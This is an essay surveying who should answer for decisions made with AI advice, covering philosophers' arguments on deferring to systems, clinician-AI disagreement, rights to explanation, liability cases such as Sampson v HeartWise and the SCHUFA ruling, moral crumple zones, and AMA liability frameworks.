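As Rooksby reconstructs the argument, a worker is epistemically enslaved if she has good reason to trust a system, cannot assess its answers herself, and works in conditions that rule out checking. In these conditions, nobody can follow everything the computers do, and the software may contain errors. She must decide quickly and cannot call in outside help, so she has no chance to question the system as she might a human expert. She therefore doesn't know the grounds for what she accepts as true. Van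 den Hoven infers that she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others, and that she is not morally responsible for a disaster that follows.

Rooksby objects that this would excuse far too many people. We all depend, often under time pressure, on mechanics, engineers and physicists whose claims we cannot check, and we don't usually think this removes our responsibility. She also denies that the worker has to believe the system. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. The controller can keep believing her eyes and still act on the report, because the system is generally more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, she can argue that it was rational to defer, but not that she had no choice.

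Sometimes the worker can also choose how to respond to the information. Van den Hoven discussed French police officers who shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed his car as stolen. Rooksby accepts that the officers may have had no way to discover the error. But the report of a stolen car was not an instruction to shoot, and assuming they had less deadly options, they are answerable for the shooting.

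The controller's defence is a reason for trusting the system, but not for thinking that the runway was clear. Millar and Kerr think that a reason for trusting the system is enough when there is no time for more. Berz wants doctors to have reasons for believing the particular conclusion as well, at least before the law requires them to obey.

Van den Hoven's own remedy was what he called meta-task responsibility, the duty of anyone who takes on a task to make sure that conditions allow them to do it without causing harm. Rooksby thinks this asks too much of individuals, because an ordinary employee can't find programming errors that the designers missed, and a junior one can hardly check the information her superiors give her. She would place the duty first on the organisation, which could then assign the checking to particular people, give them the time and training to do it, and give staff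 a way to report problems. On this view the delegator also bears some responsibility, because a hospital that leaves its nurses two minutes to decide has helped create the conditions in which they cannot check.

### What a doctor owes when the system disagrees

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a track record cannot resolve a disagreement about one patient, because it is only a "global argument", a reason to trust an adviser in general. When two physicians disagree, the one in charge may not dismiss the other's opinion without justification, but they can exchange reasons and one may persuade the other. A physician who disagrees with a machine must also justify rejecting its answer, but cannot exchange reasons with it.

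They compare the system to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. However good the colleague's record was, they say, we would not allow the physician simply to adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer share responsibility for it. They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician needs to do nothing more if the system confirms the diagnosis but must ask another physician if the system contradicts it. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they acknowledge that a physician might look at the system's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. A system that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis would make this harder.

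The comparison with the dead colleague shows that nobody is left to share the responsibility, but not that the colleague was probably wrong. In the earlier example, the system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and doctors are right in 70%. If everyone's errors are independent, the system is right and two doctors are both wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 8.1%, of cases. The system is wrong and both doctors are right in 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%. So when both doctors disagree with the system, the system is right 62% of the time. A hospital that let the two doctors outvote it would have better documented decisions but worse results, unless the doctors' discussion turned up something that their separate opinions would not.

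Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, also raise practical problems. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Finding a second doctor takes time, and that doctor might recommend yet another treatment. The first doctor also has more than two options, because the system's answer might lead them to reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first.

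In their example, the system has compared the patient with many similar ones, and the doctor has heard the patient describe bad experiences with blood thinners, so each has evidence that the other lacks. This suggests that the doctor can give a kind of reason without knowing how the system works: "The system did not have this information about the patient, and it matters because ..." Hart's objection had the same form. A delegator can adopt a rule that lets staff override the system when they can name a relevant fact that it didn't have.

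Pozzi and colleagues also reject the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. Jongsma and Sand had already argued against Kempt and Nagel, in *Agree to disagree*, that the burden of proof is symmetrical. The doctor and the system may both be wrong, as they are in 30 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example, and no rule about disagreements would detect those errors.

One reply is that human experts often can't explain themselves either. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human decisions can be as opaque as an algorithm's, and that demanding more of the algorithm than the kind of reasons people give one another would be a double standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

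Kempt and Nagel accept that experts' mental pathways are hidden, but point out that doctors explain a diagnosis by citing evidence and medical theory, which colleagues can challenge, rather than by describing those pathways. This seems right, and it makes the value of a reason depend less on whether it caused the decision. Hart may have felt uneasy before he noticed the catheter, but anyone could look at the catheter, and failing kidneys cannot clear fluid. By the same standard, though, a fact in an AI system's output could justify a treatment even if the system reached its answer in some other way, provided someone can check the fact and see why it matters.

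### Reasons for the people affected

Like courts and colleagues, the people an automated system makes decisions about may want reasons. Binns (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that organisations using such systems owe these people a justification. But reasonable people disagree about what counts as good evidence and which outcomes matter most. Binns therefore turns to public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who impose rules on everyone should justify them by principles that everyone could reasonably accept.

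This applies to the weights behind a rule, such as counting a missed infection as nine times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. A hospital could defend that number by pointing to deaths, side effects and drug resistance, which patients with very different outlooks can recognise as relevant, but not by saying that the supplier chose it.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases her argument on informed self-advocacy: people need to be able to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to adjust their conduct to the rules. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to avoid. Someone whose benefits have stopped, for example, needs to know which rule the agency applied and which facts about her led to the result, so that she can correct a wrong income figure or argue that the rule is unfair. Being told that the system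 is right in 95% of cases doesn't help her do either. In medicine, *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* similarly argues that consent still requires doctors to tell patients the reasons for a recommended therapy, even if AI makes those reasons harder to obtain.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what a right to explanation requires, and would evaluate them by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Both criticisms are stronger where the affected person can do nothing with an explanation. An unconscious emergency patient cannot advocate for herself, and she has more to gain from a system that works than from an explanation. Good average outcomes won't restore payments to the woman who has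 lost her benefits, but she can do a great deal with an explanation.

### Explanations that are not the real reasons

A duty to explain can also lead people to make up explanations. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compared three organisations in which experts had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule. The researchers observed the experts at work and interviewed them and their clients.

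An AI system took over loan decisions at a large German bank in 2017. For each rejection, it gave the loan consultant a page of reasons, which consultants often found baffling. Many kept the page from the customer and gave their own explanations instead. One admitted that it was convenient to blame inflation or a new income threshold, since the customer had no way of knowing. In one observed meeting, another consultant told a customer that he had a problematic credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. Customers rarely argued, and some decided to try another bank.

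Seed sorters at a biotechnology company began in a similar way. When a machine rejected a batch, they would mention the colour or size of the seeds, "even if that was not the reason from the model", one said. But they dealt with the same supply chain managers every week, and the managers complained that such answers didn't help them decide where to send the seed. The sorters studied the machine's images, noticed patterns, and started small research projects to see how those patterns related to growth in the field. Their later explanations were much more useful. In the third organisation, a consumer goods firm, recruiters openly showed managers the system's personality scores and graphs, though one said she had no idea why the system had picked out particular traits.

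The study, which concerns how experts keep their authority over clients, shows that someone can give a plausible explanation without knowing the system's reasons, or while choosing not to pass them on. Even the page the bank's system produced contained only rules that approximated its decision. The study did not measure how often the experts' explanations were false. Pozzi and colleagues also warn that explanations generated for doctors may give them a false sense of justification.

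A requirement to "explain the decision" is therefore too loose for a delegator. The bank nominally met such a requirement whenever a consultant spoke to a customer. A better rule would require staff to pass on the system's stated reasons, label their own interpretation as such, and keep both on file. The seed sorters' experience suggests also giving explanations to people who will use them and can come back with questions.

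### A system that is worse for 2% of patients

Suppose a hospital makes yes-or-no diagnoses for 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare condition that affects how their scans look. Doctors are right 80% of the time for patients with or without the condition. The AI system is right 90% of the time for the other 9,800 patients but only 60% of the time for these 200. Its overall accuracy is 89.4%, so it beats the doctors if we compare only averages.

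| Who has final authority | Errors among the 9,800 | Errors among the 200 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, for everyone | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| The system, for everyone | 980 | 80 | 1,060 |
| Doctors for the 200, the system for the rest | 980 | 40 | 1,020 |
| Doctors for patients flagged by an imperfect test, the system for the rest | 1,029 | 50 | 1,079 |

If the system decides for everyone, the delegator can justify this to the larger group because it halves their risk of a wrong diagnosis, from 20% to 10%. But the delegator would have to tell the 200 that their risk doubled, from 20% to 40%, because the rule was better for other people. That is hard to defend when the hospital knows who the 200 are, because it could let doctors decide for them and make fewer errors in total. Millar and Kerr should agree, since the best evidence about these patients favours the doctors, so both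 views recommend the same rule here.

The answer changes if nobody can identify the 200 in time. Each arriving patient then has a 2% chance of belonging to the group, and faces a 10.6% risk of error with the system and a 20% risk with the doctors. The delegator can tell a harmed member of the group, "Neither of us could have known that you were in it, and given everything we could have known, the system was the safer choice for you." This reason is addressed to that patient, although it consists entirely of statistics. It fails if a question on the admission form would have identified the condition.

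The two views lead to different choices in the last row of the table. Suppose a quick test flags 150 of the 200 patients, but also wrongly flags 490 of the others, and doctors decide for everyone it flags. Errors in the small group fall from 80 to 50, while errors in the large group rise from 980 to 1,029. The hospital makes 19 more errors in all, so a delegator who counts only correct answers would not use the test. Berz's concern for small groups favours using it, and the delegator could tell members of the large group that their risk rises from 10% to 10.5%, and members of the small group that theirs falls from 40% to 25%. Someone in the large group could still object that 49 people suffered an extra error, and the reply that each faced only a small added risk will not satisfy everyone.

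All of this assumes that the hospital has figures for the group. A trial with 1,000 ordinary patients would include about 20 members of the group, and on average the system would be right in about 12 of those cases and the doctors in about 16. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the hospital would have to recruit patients from the group deliberately. It can't do this for every group, and any figure for "patients like you" is always an average over some group. But it can start with conditions that doctors have reason to think will cause the system to make errors.

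Berz argues that if a hospital knows a system is less reliable for a group, doctors may have to tell patients in that group about the added risk. If nobody has tested the system on the group and no weakness is known, she thinks there may be no such duty. That alone would reward hospitals for not testing. But she also says that relying on a system for patients on whom nobody has validated it could be negligent, so a hospital that avoided testing might avoid a duty to disclose the risk while exposing itself to a negligence claim.

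## The view that the human who makes the final decision should answer for it

Millar and Kerr want the delegator to justify the choice of adviser, and Berz wants the doctor to justify the treatment. On an older, simpler view, whoever makes the final decision in a case should answer for it, whatever advice they took. People who apply this view to AI usually add that the final decision-maker must be human.

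Their argument starts with the accountability of licensed professionals. A doctor has a name, has passed examinations and can lose her licence. If a patient dies, the family's lawyer can ask what she saw and why she did not order another test, and she may lose money or her career if her answer is bad. She knows this in advance, so she has a reason to check her judgment, and the patient has a reason to trust her. A hospital can switch off an AI system that made a fatal error, but no one can question it under oath or threaten its livelihood.

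Naming one person beforehand also gets around the problem of many hands, because the family knows from the start whom to ask.

The view allows doctors to use the system. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a doctor could sign every one of the system's answers, get more of them right than she would alone, and still be the person who decided. But she might not be able to explain any of those decisions, and most of the problems with the view come from this.

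### Who is liable at present

For decades, aviation rules have held the human with the final say responsible. The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites a US federal regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. Courts have consistently upheld the regulation, although software now does much of the flying.

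American medicine has a similar default. According to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, health care providers in most US states remain liable when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). "Provider" covers hospitals as well as doctors, and Anderson also said that "right now it's the health system" that is responsible. The default therefore places liability on the medical side rather than on the developer, but it doesn't settle how doctors and hospitals should divide it.

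Anderson thinks responsibility is less clear for AI agents that act more independently, and he described a standoff between hospitals and AI companies over who will take it. He said Utah was considering shared liability. Doctronic, the company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance. Anderson sees this as a sign that technology companies may come to accept part of the risk.

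A lawsuit over a heart screening shows how the default can work in court. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. The software applied set protocols, so it was closer to an older, rule-based expert system than to a model that learns from data.

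According to the report, Sampson's heart ultrasound was in the normal range. One of the clinic's doctors had also read his EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal. Sampson's mother said a nurse practitioner went through the report with him in September and agreed that he was healthy. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

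His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise. HeartWise relied on its licence, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". It compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court agreed that the negligence claim against the company failed.

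Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The judgment also depended on what Alicia Sampson had alleged and what evidence she had. The court used the licence to determine each side's responsibilities. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and supply accurate protocols, while the doctors had to interpret the results and make a diagnosis. Sampson had not alleged that HeartWise did its own job badly, and she had no evidence that it had. Her cardiology expert said the programme was meant for people in their fifties and criticised the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. The mistakes she did allege were in medical care, and she had conceded that Alabama's malpractice statute did not cover HeartWise. A family with evidence that the software's protocols were wrong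 would have a stronger claim, even against a company with the same licence clause.

The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise because there was substantial evidence that Joshua Sampson had relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic. It also sent the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic back to the trial court, because these defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. It did not decide whether anyone at the clinic had been careless.

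One of the doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. He believed that HeartWise had received only the measurements. The clinic had four weeks between the tests and the follow-up appointment, and its contract gave it the final decision. If the final decision-maker should answer, then the clinic should explain why nobody looked at the film, and here that seems correct.

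### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some protection against having no human decision-maker. They have the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

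An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Even in these cases, an automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

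A company could try to avoid all this by paying an employee to approve whatever the computer produces and then saying that a human had decided. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a version of this problem involving two companies in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

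The CJEU disagreed. It held that where a score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank might have to explain it, but generally could not, because SCHUFA had never told the bank how the score worked. The applicant would then be unable to get an explanation from either company.

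This ruling is a problem for the view that whoever signs the letter made the final decision. A loan officer may well have signed the refusal, but the court looked at what had determined the result. It did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision, so a lender that treats the score as one factor among several may fall outside the ruling. The court also did not clear the bank of responsibility.

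### Human control as a political principle

Political and religious leaders took up a broader form of the view in late 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The first of his four proposed guardrails is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He was talking mainly about advanced systems that might improve themselves without human direction, and he did not discuss which doctor or official should answer for an individual decision.

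Pope Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* (2026). He mentioned people whose names end up on target lists or in border control databases, and said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force need human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible".

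Neither leader concluded that the human closest to the decision should take all the blame. In a message the year before, the Pope held that responsibility begins with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, and that users share in it, according to Catholic News Agency's *AI developers, users share responsibility to promote good of humanity* (2025). Someone can insist that a human must answer for every decision without believing that it should always be the person who signed.

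### The moral crumple zone

The person who signs may have had too little time to disagree, or may not have known what the system's answer was based on. A junior employee may not have dared to object. Elish calls what can happen next a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

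One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In normal flight, an Airbus's computers override any pilot input that would take the plane outside safe limits. That night, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the computers handed primary control to the pilots and withdrew many of the usual protections. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, and the plane climbed until it stalled, meaning that its wings began to lose lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

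The cockpit's design then made things worse. Neither pilot could feel through his stick what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer classed the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

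French investigators listed the sensors, the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish also notes that regulators count an autopilot as working properly as long as it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

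Elish allows that the pilots may have done something wrong, saying that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover when the first stall warning sounded. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She grants the main premise of the view she criticises, that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot be accountable to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, although designers and managers are human too.

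Elish's evidence also comes mostly from press coverage and official reports on a few famous accidents, so it does not show how often the nearest human takes the blame. One of her own cases is a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because investigators had months to trace it before the story became public.

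### What real control requires

Defenders of human responsibility can accept all this and reply that the remedy is to give the human real control. The human then needs enough time to check, the relevant information, the competence to judge it, and the freedom to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a doctor has to sign 120 AI-written reports in an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can check only 40 and must sign the other 80 with almost no checking. She can reasonably answer for how she chose the 40, but she had no chance to find errors in the other 80 that only a full check would have revealed.

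More time would not have helped the loan officer in the SCHUFA case, who did not know what had gone into the score. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a similar problem in 1979, because their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. They inferred the level from a tank that stayed full during the accident. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Bettelheim reports a worry that a medical system could base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician might be unable to check what it had used. A signer therefore needs to see the main inputs as well as the answer, preferably with a warning when something is missing.

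Competence is harder to maintain, because a good system takes away the practice it requires. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, mainly monitoring the automation. Elish cites research showing that skills fade when automation takes over and that pilots generally become less aware of what the plane is doing. Regular practice without the system would help, but the hospital would have to pay for the slower hours. A licence that shows someone was competent when she qualified doesn't establish that she can still do the task after five years of approving a machine's answers.

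Whether people are free to reject an AI's advice depends on what happens to them when they do. If Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in California, described her hospital's override rules correctly, which the hospital disputes, she knew enough to disagree with the sepsis alert but lacked the authority to act on that disagreement. An override button does little for a nurse who expects a disciplinary meeting after pressing it, or who can agree with one click but has to write a page of justification to disagree.

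Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. A skilled cardiologist with an hour to spare still cannot correct an error in data she never sees. Even a signer who has everything she needs may accept the machine's output with too little checking, a tendency called automation bias. The researcher Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to faulty systems.

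Sometimes nobody can reasonably meet the conditions. Google's self-driving car programme decided it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does nearly all the driving and a human has to take over in an emergency, so it changed its plans. Changing course seems more honest than keeping a person behind the wheel mainly to have someone to blame. If a system has to act faster than anyone can check, the delegator should say that the system has final authority and be ready to defend that choice.

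### When a signature carries responsibility

A person who signs off on a decision is responsible for it to the extent that they could have noticed a problem and done something about it. The doctors at the Albertville clinic had weeks in which they could have looked at the film and referred the patient to a cardiologist, and nothing in their contract with HeartWise stopped them. If the trial court finds that they were careless, the software's report will be a weak excuse. The loan officer who must refuse anyone with a low score, and who cannot see how the agency calculated it, is much less responsible, because her signature records only that the bank applied its policy.

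Many signers fall between these two. The doctor with 120 reports is not to blame for an error she had no time to find. But if the form reads "reviewed and approved", she has signed 80 statements she knows to be untrue, and she bears some blame for that. She bears less if she warned her manager and was told to carry on. Even if she is not to blame, she is worth questioning after an accident, because she can tell investigators how many reports she had to sign and whom she warned.

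A hospital's records may not show why a doctor signed the system's answers. In the example of 1,000 cases, a doctor who made up her own mind first would disagree with the system 340 times. Suppose the log shows that she overruled it twice. The hospital may have told her to follow the system. She may have decided to defer to it, which would be sensible, since it is right in most of the disagreements. Or she may have stopped looking at the patients' files. If she was following a rule, she should answer for whether the rule covered the patient and whether she ignored an obvious warning sign, while the delegator answers for the rule. If she chose to defer, she has to defend that choice. If she had time to read the files and didn't, she was negligent, even though 900 of the answers she signed were correct.

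The hospital could find out more by asking her to sign a more precise statement. The statement could say either that she had examined the evidence and agreed with the recommendation, or that she had followed the protocol without forming her own view. Few doctors would sign the second unless the hospital had first agreed in writing to answer for the protocol.

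## The view that the institution and the maker should answer for it

A hospital that agreed to answer for its protocol would be accepting responsibility for things it already controls. It chooses the system, writes the override rule, sets the number of nurses on each shift, and decides whether anyone checks the results. The company that built the system knows things the hospital can't easily find out, such as which kinds of patients were missing from the training data. People who think responsibility should follow control therefore want the hospital and the company to answer first, and the doctor or nurse to answer only for the choices they still had.

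In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the legal scholar Mello presents a teaching case about Ms Dee, a bedside nurse whose hospital uses a sepsis tool called VitalSign. The tool scans 60 factors in each patient's records every 15 minutes and alerts her when the predicted risk is 25% or higher. It runs 48 scans per patient in a twelve-hour shift, far more than she could check.

Whoever set the alert threshold at 25% made a judgement about harm. If an alert leads straight to treatment, then by the break-even rule in the earlier infection example, a 25% threshold makes sense if leaving sepsis untreated is three times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it. For a patient with failing kidneys, needless fluids might do as much harm as untreated sepsis, in which case the threshold should be 50%. Ms Dee might notice that one patient's kidneys are failing, but only the hospital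 or the maker can change the threshold for every patient.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Control also affects who has a reason to look for errors. Suppose 200 hospitals use a sepsis system that gives bad advice about dialysis patients. Over a three-year contract, the flaw causes an average of $30,000 in harm per hospital, or $6 million in all. The maker could find and fix it for $500,000, while a single hospital would have to spend $100,000 just to find it. If the contract makes hospitals pay for the harm, a hospital acting alone would lose money by looking for the flaw, and the maker would save nothing. If the maker has to pay for the harm, it will spend the $500,000 to avoid paying $6 million.

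The hospitals could share the cost of a test, but they would first have to suspect a flaw. Other failures can be prevented more cheaply by the hospital than by the maker. If the alerts are accurate but a nurse with twelve patients can't respond to the alerts, the hospital can hire another nurse, while the maker can do very little.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, adopted this reasoning in 2019. It held that liability should encourage whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm to do so. If a requirement to use a system stops anyone from reducing the risk, the AMA wanted whoever imposed the requirement to be liable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*. It also wanted developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance,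 and it opposed gag clauses, which stop customers from talking about a product's flaws.

At least one maker welcomed these terms. Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore, which checks images of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting them. Its founder, Michael Abramoff, said the company had for years argued that developers should be liable and had accepted liability itself. A company with a well-tested product for one narrow task can probably accept liability more easily than one whose product answers any medical question.

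### What the AMA asked for in 2026

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argued that physicians shouldn't have to stand between an AI system and patient harm when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control. Muoio (2026) reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the framework covers failures as well as decisions and actions, and builds on the AMA's guidance on how organisations should govern these systems.

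The AMA also objected to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In such a clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses. If a hospital has made this promise to the maker and a patient wins a lawsuit against the maker, the hospital pays. The maker then has less reason to fix the product, even though a court has found the maker at fault.

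An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a website for physicians, complained about terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It said these terms might have been tolerable when software scheduled appointments, but not when it writes suicide risk assessments. The piece called for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification", meaning the vendor would protect the clinician. Hospitals may find this protection hard to get. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warned that vendors may resist broad promises of this kind, especially where a customer's data helps to improve models for other clients.

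In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reported that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible if an organisation requires the use of a particular product and this leads to a harmful error.

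The case for holding the institution and the maker responsible is strongest when staff must follow the system. A hospital that takes away a doctor's choice can hardly blame her for the result. Berz distinguishes this duty to follow a system from a duty to use it. A doctor who must read the system's answer but may reject it still controls the treatment, so the requirement to read it does little to excuse her if she accepts an absurd diagnosis.

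A hospital can also make a system compulsory without saying so. A doctor with 120 reports to sign in eight hours may be free to ignore the AI's drafts, but she could not write 120 reports herself. A law that protected doctors only from written mandates would not cover her, and it would encourage hospitals to use workload instead of rules to make doctors use the system.

The phrase "as intended" creates another difficulty, because the maker usually defines the intended use. If the instructions tell physicians to verify every output independently, a doctor with four minutes per report can't use the product as intended and would lose the protection. A legislature that wanted the protection to work would have to consider whether doctors could realistically follow the instructions in the hospital where they used the product.

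### Hospitals and device makers disagree about monitoring

Hospitals accept much of the argument from control but apply it mainly to the makers. They generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform, because a hospital may not be able to find flaws in a "black box". *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups similarly argued to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, that the makers of generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them. A resolution submitted to the AMA quoted the American Hospital Association as also wanting mandatory standards for developers after a product's release.

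AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to keep its current ways of evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That position is compatible with close monitoring of dangerous products, so the two sides are not completely opposed. The FDA is considering whether it needs a new framework, but it doesn't oversee the many AI systems in hospitals that don't meet the definition of a medical device.

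Neither the maker nor the hospital could do the monitoring well alone. The maker may see how its system behaves in 200 hospitals without learning what happened to the patients. A hospital can discover that a patient sent home on Monday returned with sepsis on Wednesday, but one hospital sees few such cases. The contract should therefore require the hospital to report outcomes and the maker to warn every customer when the reports show a pattern. Otherwise, each could truthfully say that it lacked the information to notice a problem.

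### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks institutions should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. In a 2022 article, he reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

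Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must also produce evidence that the oversight will work. Second, the public, or a body that represents it, reviews the justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if they approve.

The hospital would have to test whether nurses override bad sepsis alerts more often than good ones under the time pressure of a real shift, because having an override button doesn't guarantee that they will. If they don't, the hospital could redesign the alert, openly give the system final authority, or not use it. Green wrote about government agencies, so a private hospital would need a substitute for democratic approval, perhaps a health inspectorate with patients on its panel.

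As Millar and Kerr would point out, his proposal makes an agency justify the algorithm but lets the human experts it already employs carry on without a similar test. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month like those in the earlier example, each month of review leads to 200 extra wrong diagnoses. But the hospital doesn't know this before the review, and the system might turn out to be worse than the doctors. A fair procedure would test both the system and the doctors, and would move faster when early results strongly favoured one of them.

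### What administrative law teaches about delegation

Governments have long delegated decisions while remaining answerable for them. Administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers, has rules for this that a delegator can use.

The mandate has to be clear. When Congress delegates power to an agency, American courts require it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, although they have rarely struck down a law for lacking one. An Australian case shows what can happen when nobody has settled whether a machine's output counts as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to say he would owe no more interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental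 process of making one, so he couldn't hold the office to it. Australia's Migration Act avoids this problem for certain visa decisions. It lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make them and treats them as the minister's own.

The delegator also has to record its reasons. In *Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In *State Farm* (1983), the court found that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily when it dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency doubted that the seatbelts would do much good but had not considered requiring airbags alone. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it abandoned a sepsis system because of false alarms without considering a higher alarm threshold.

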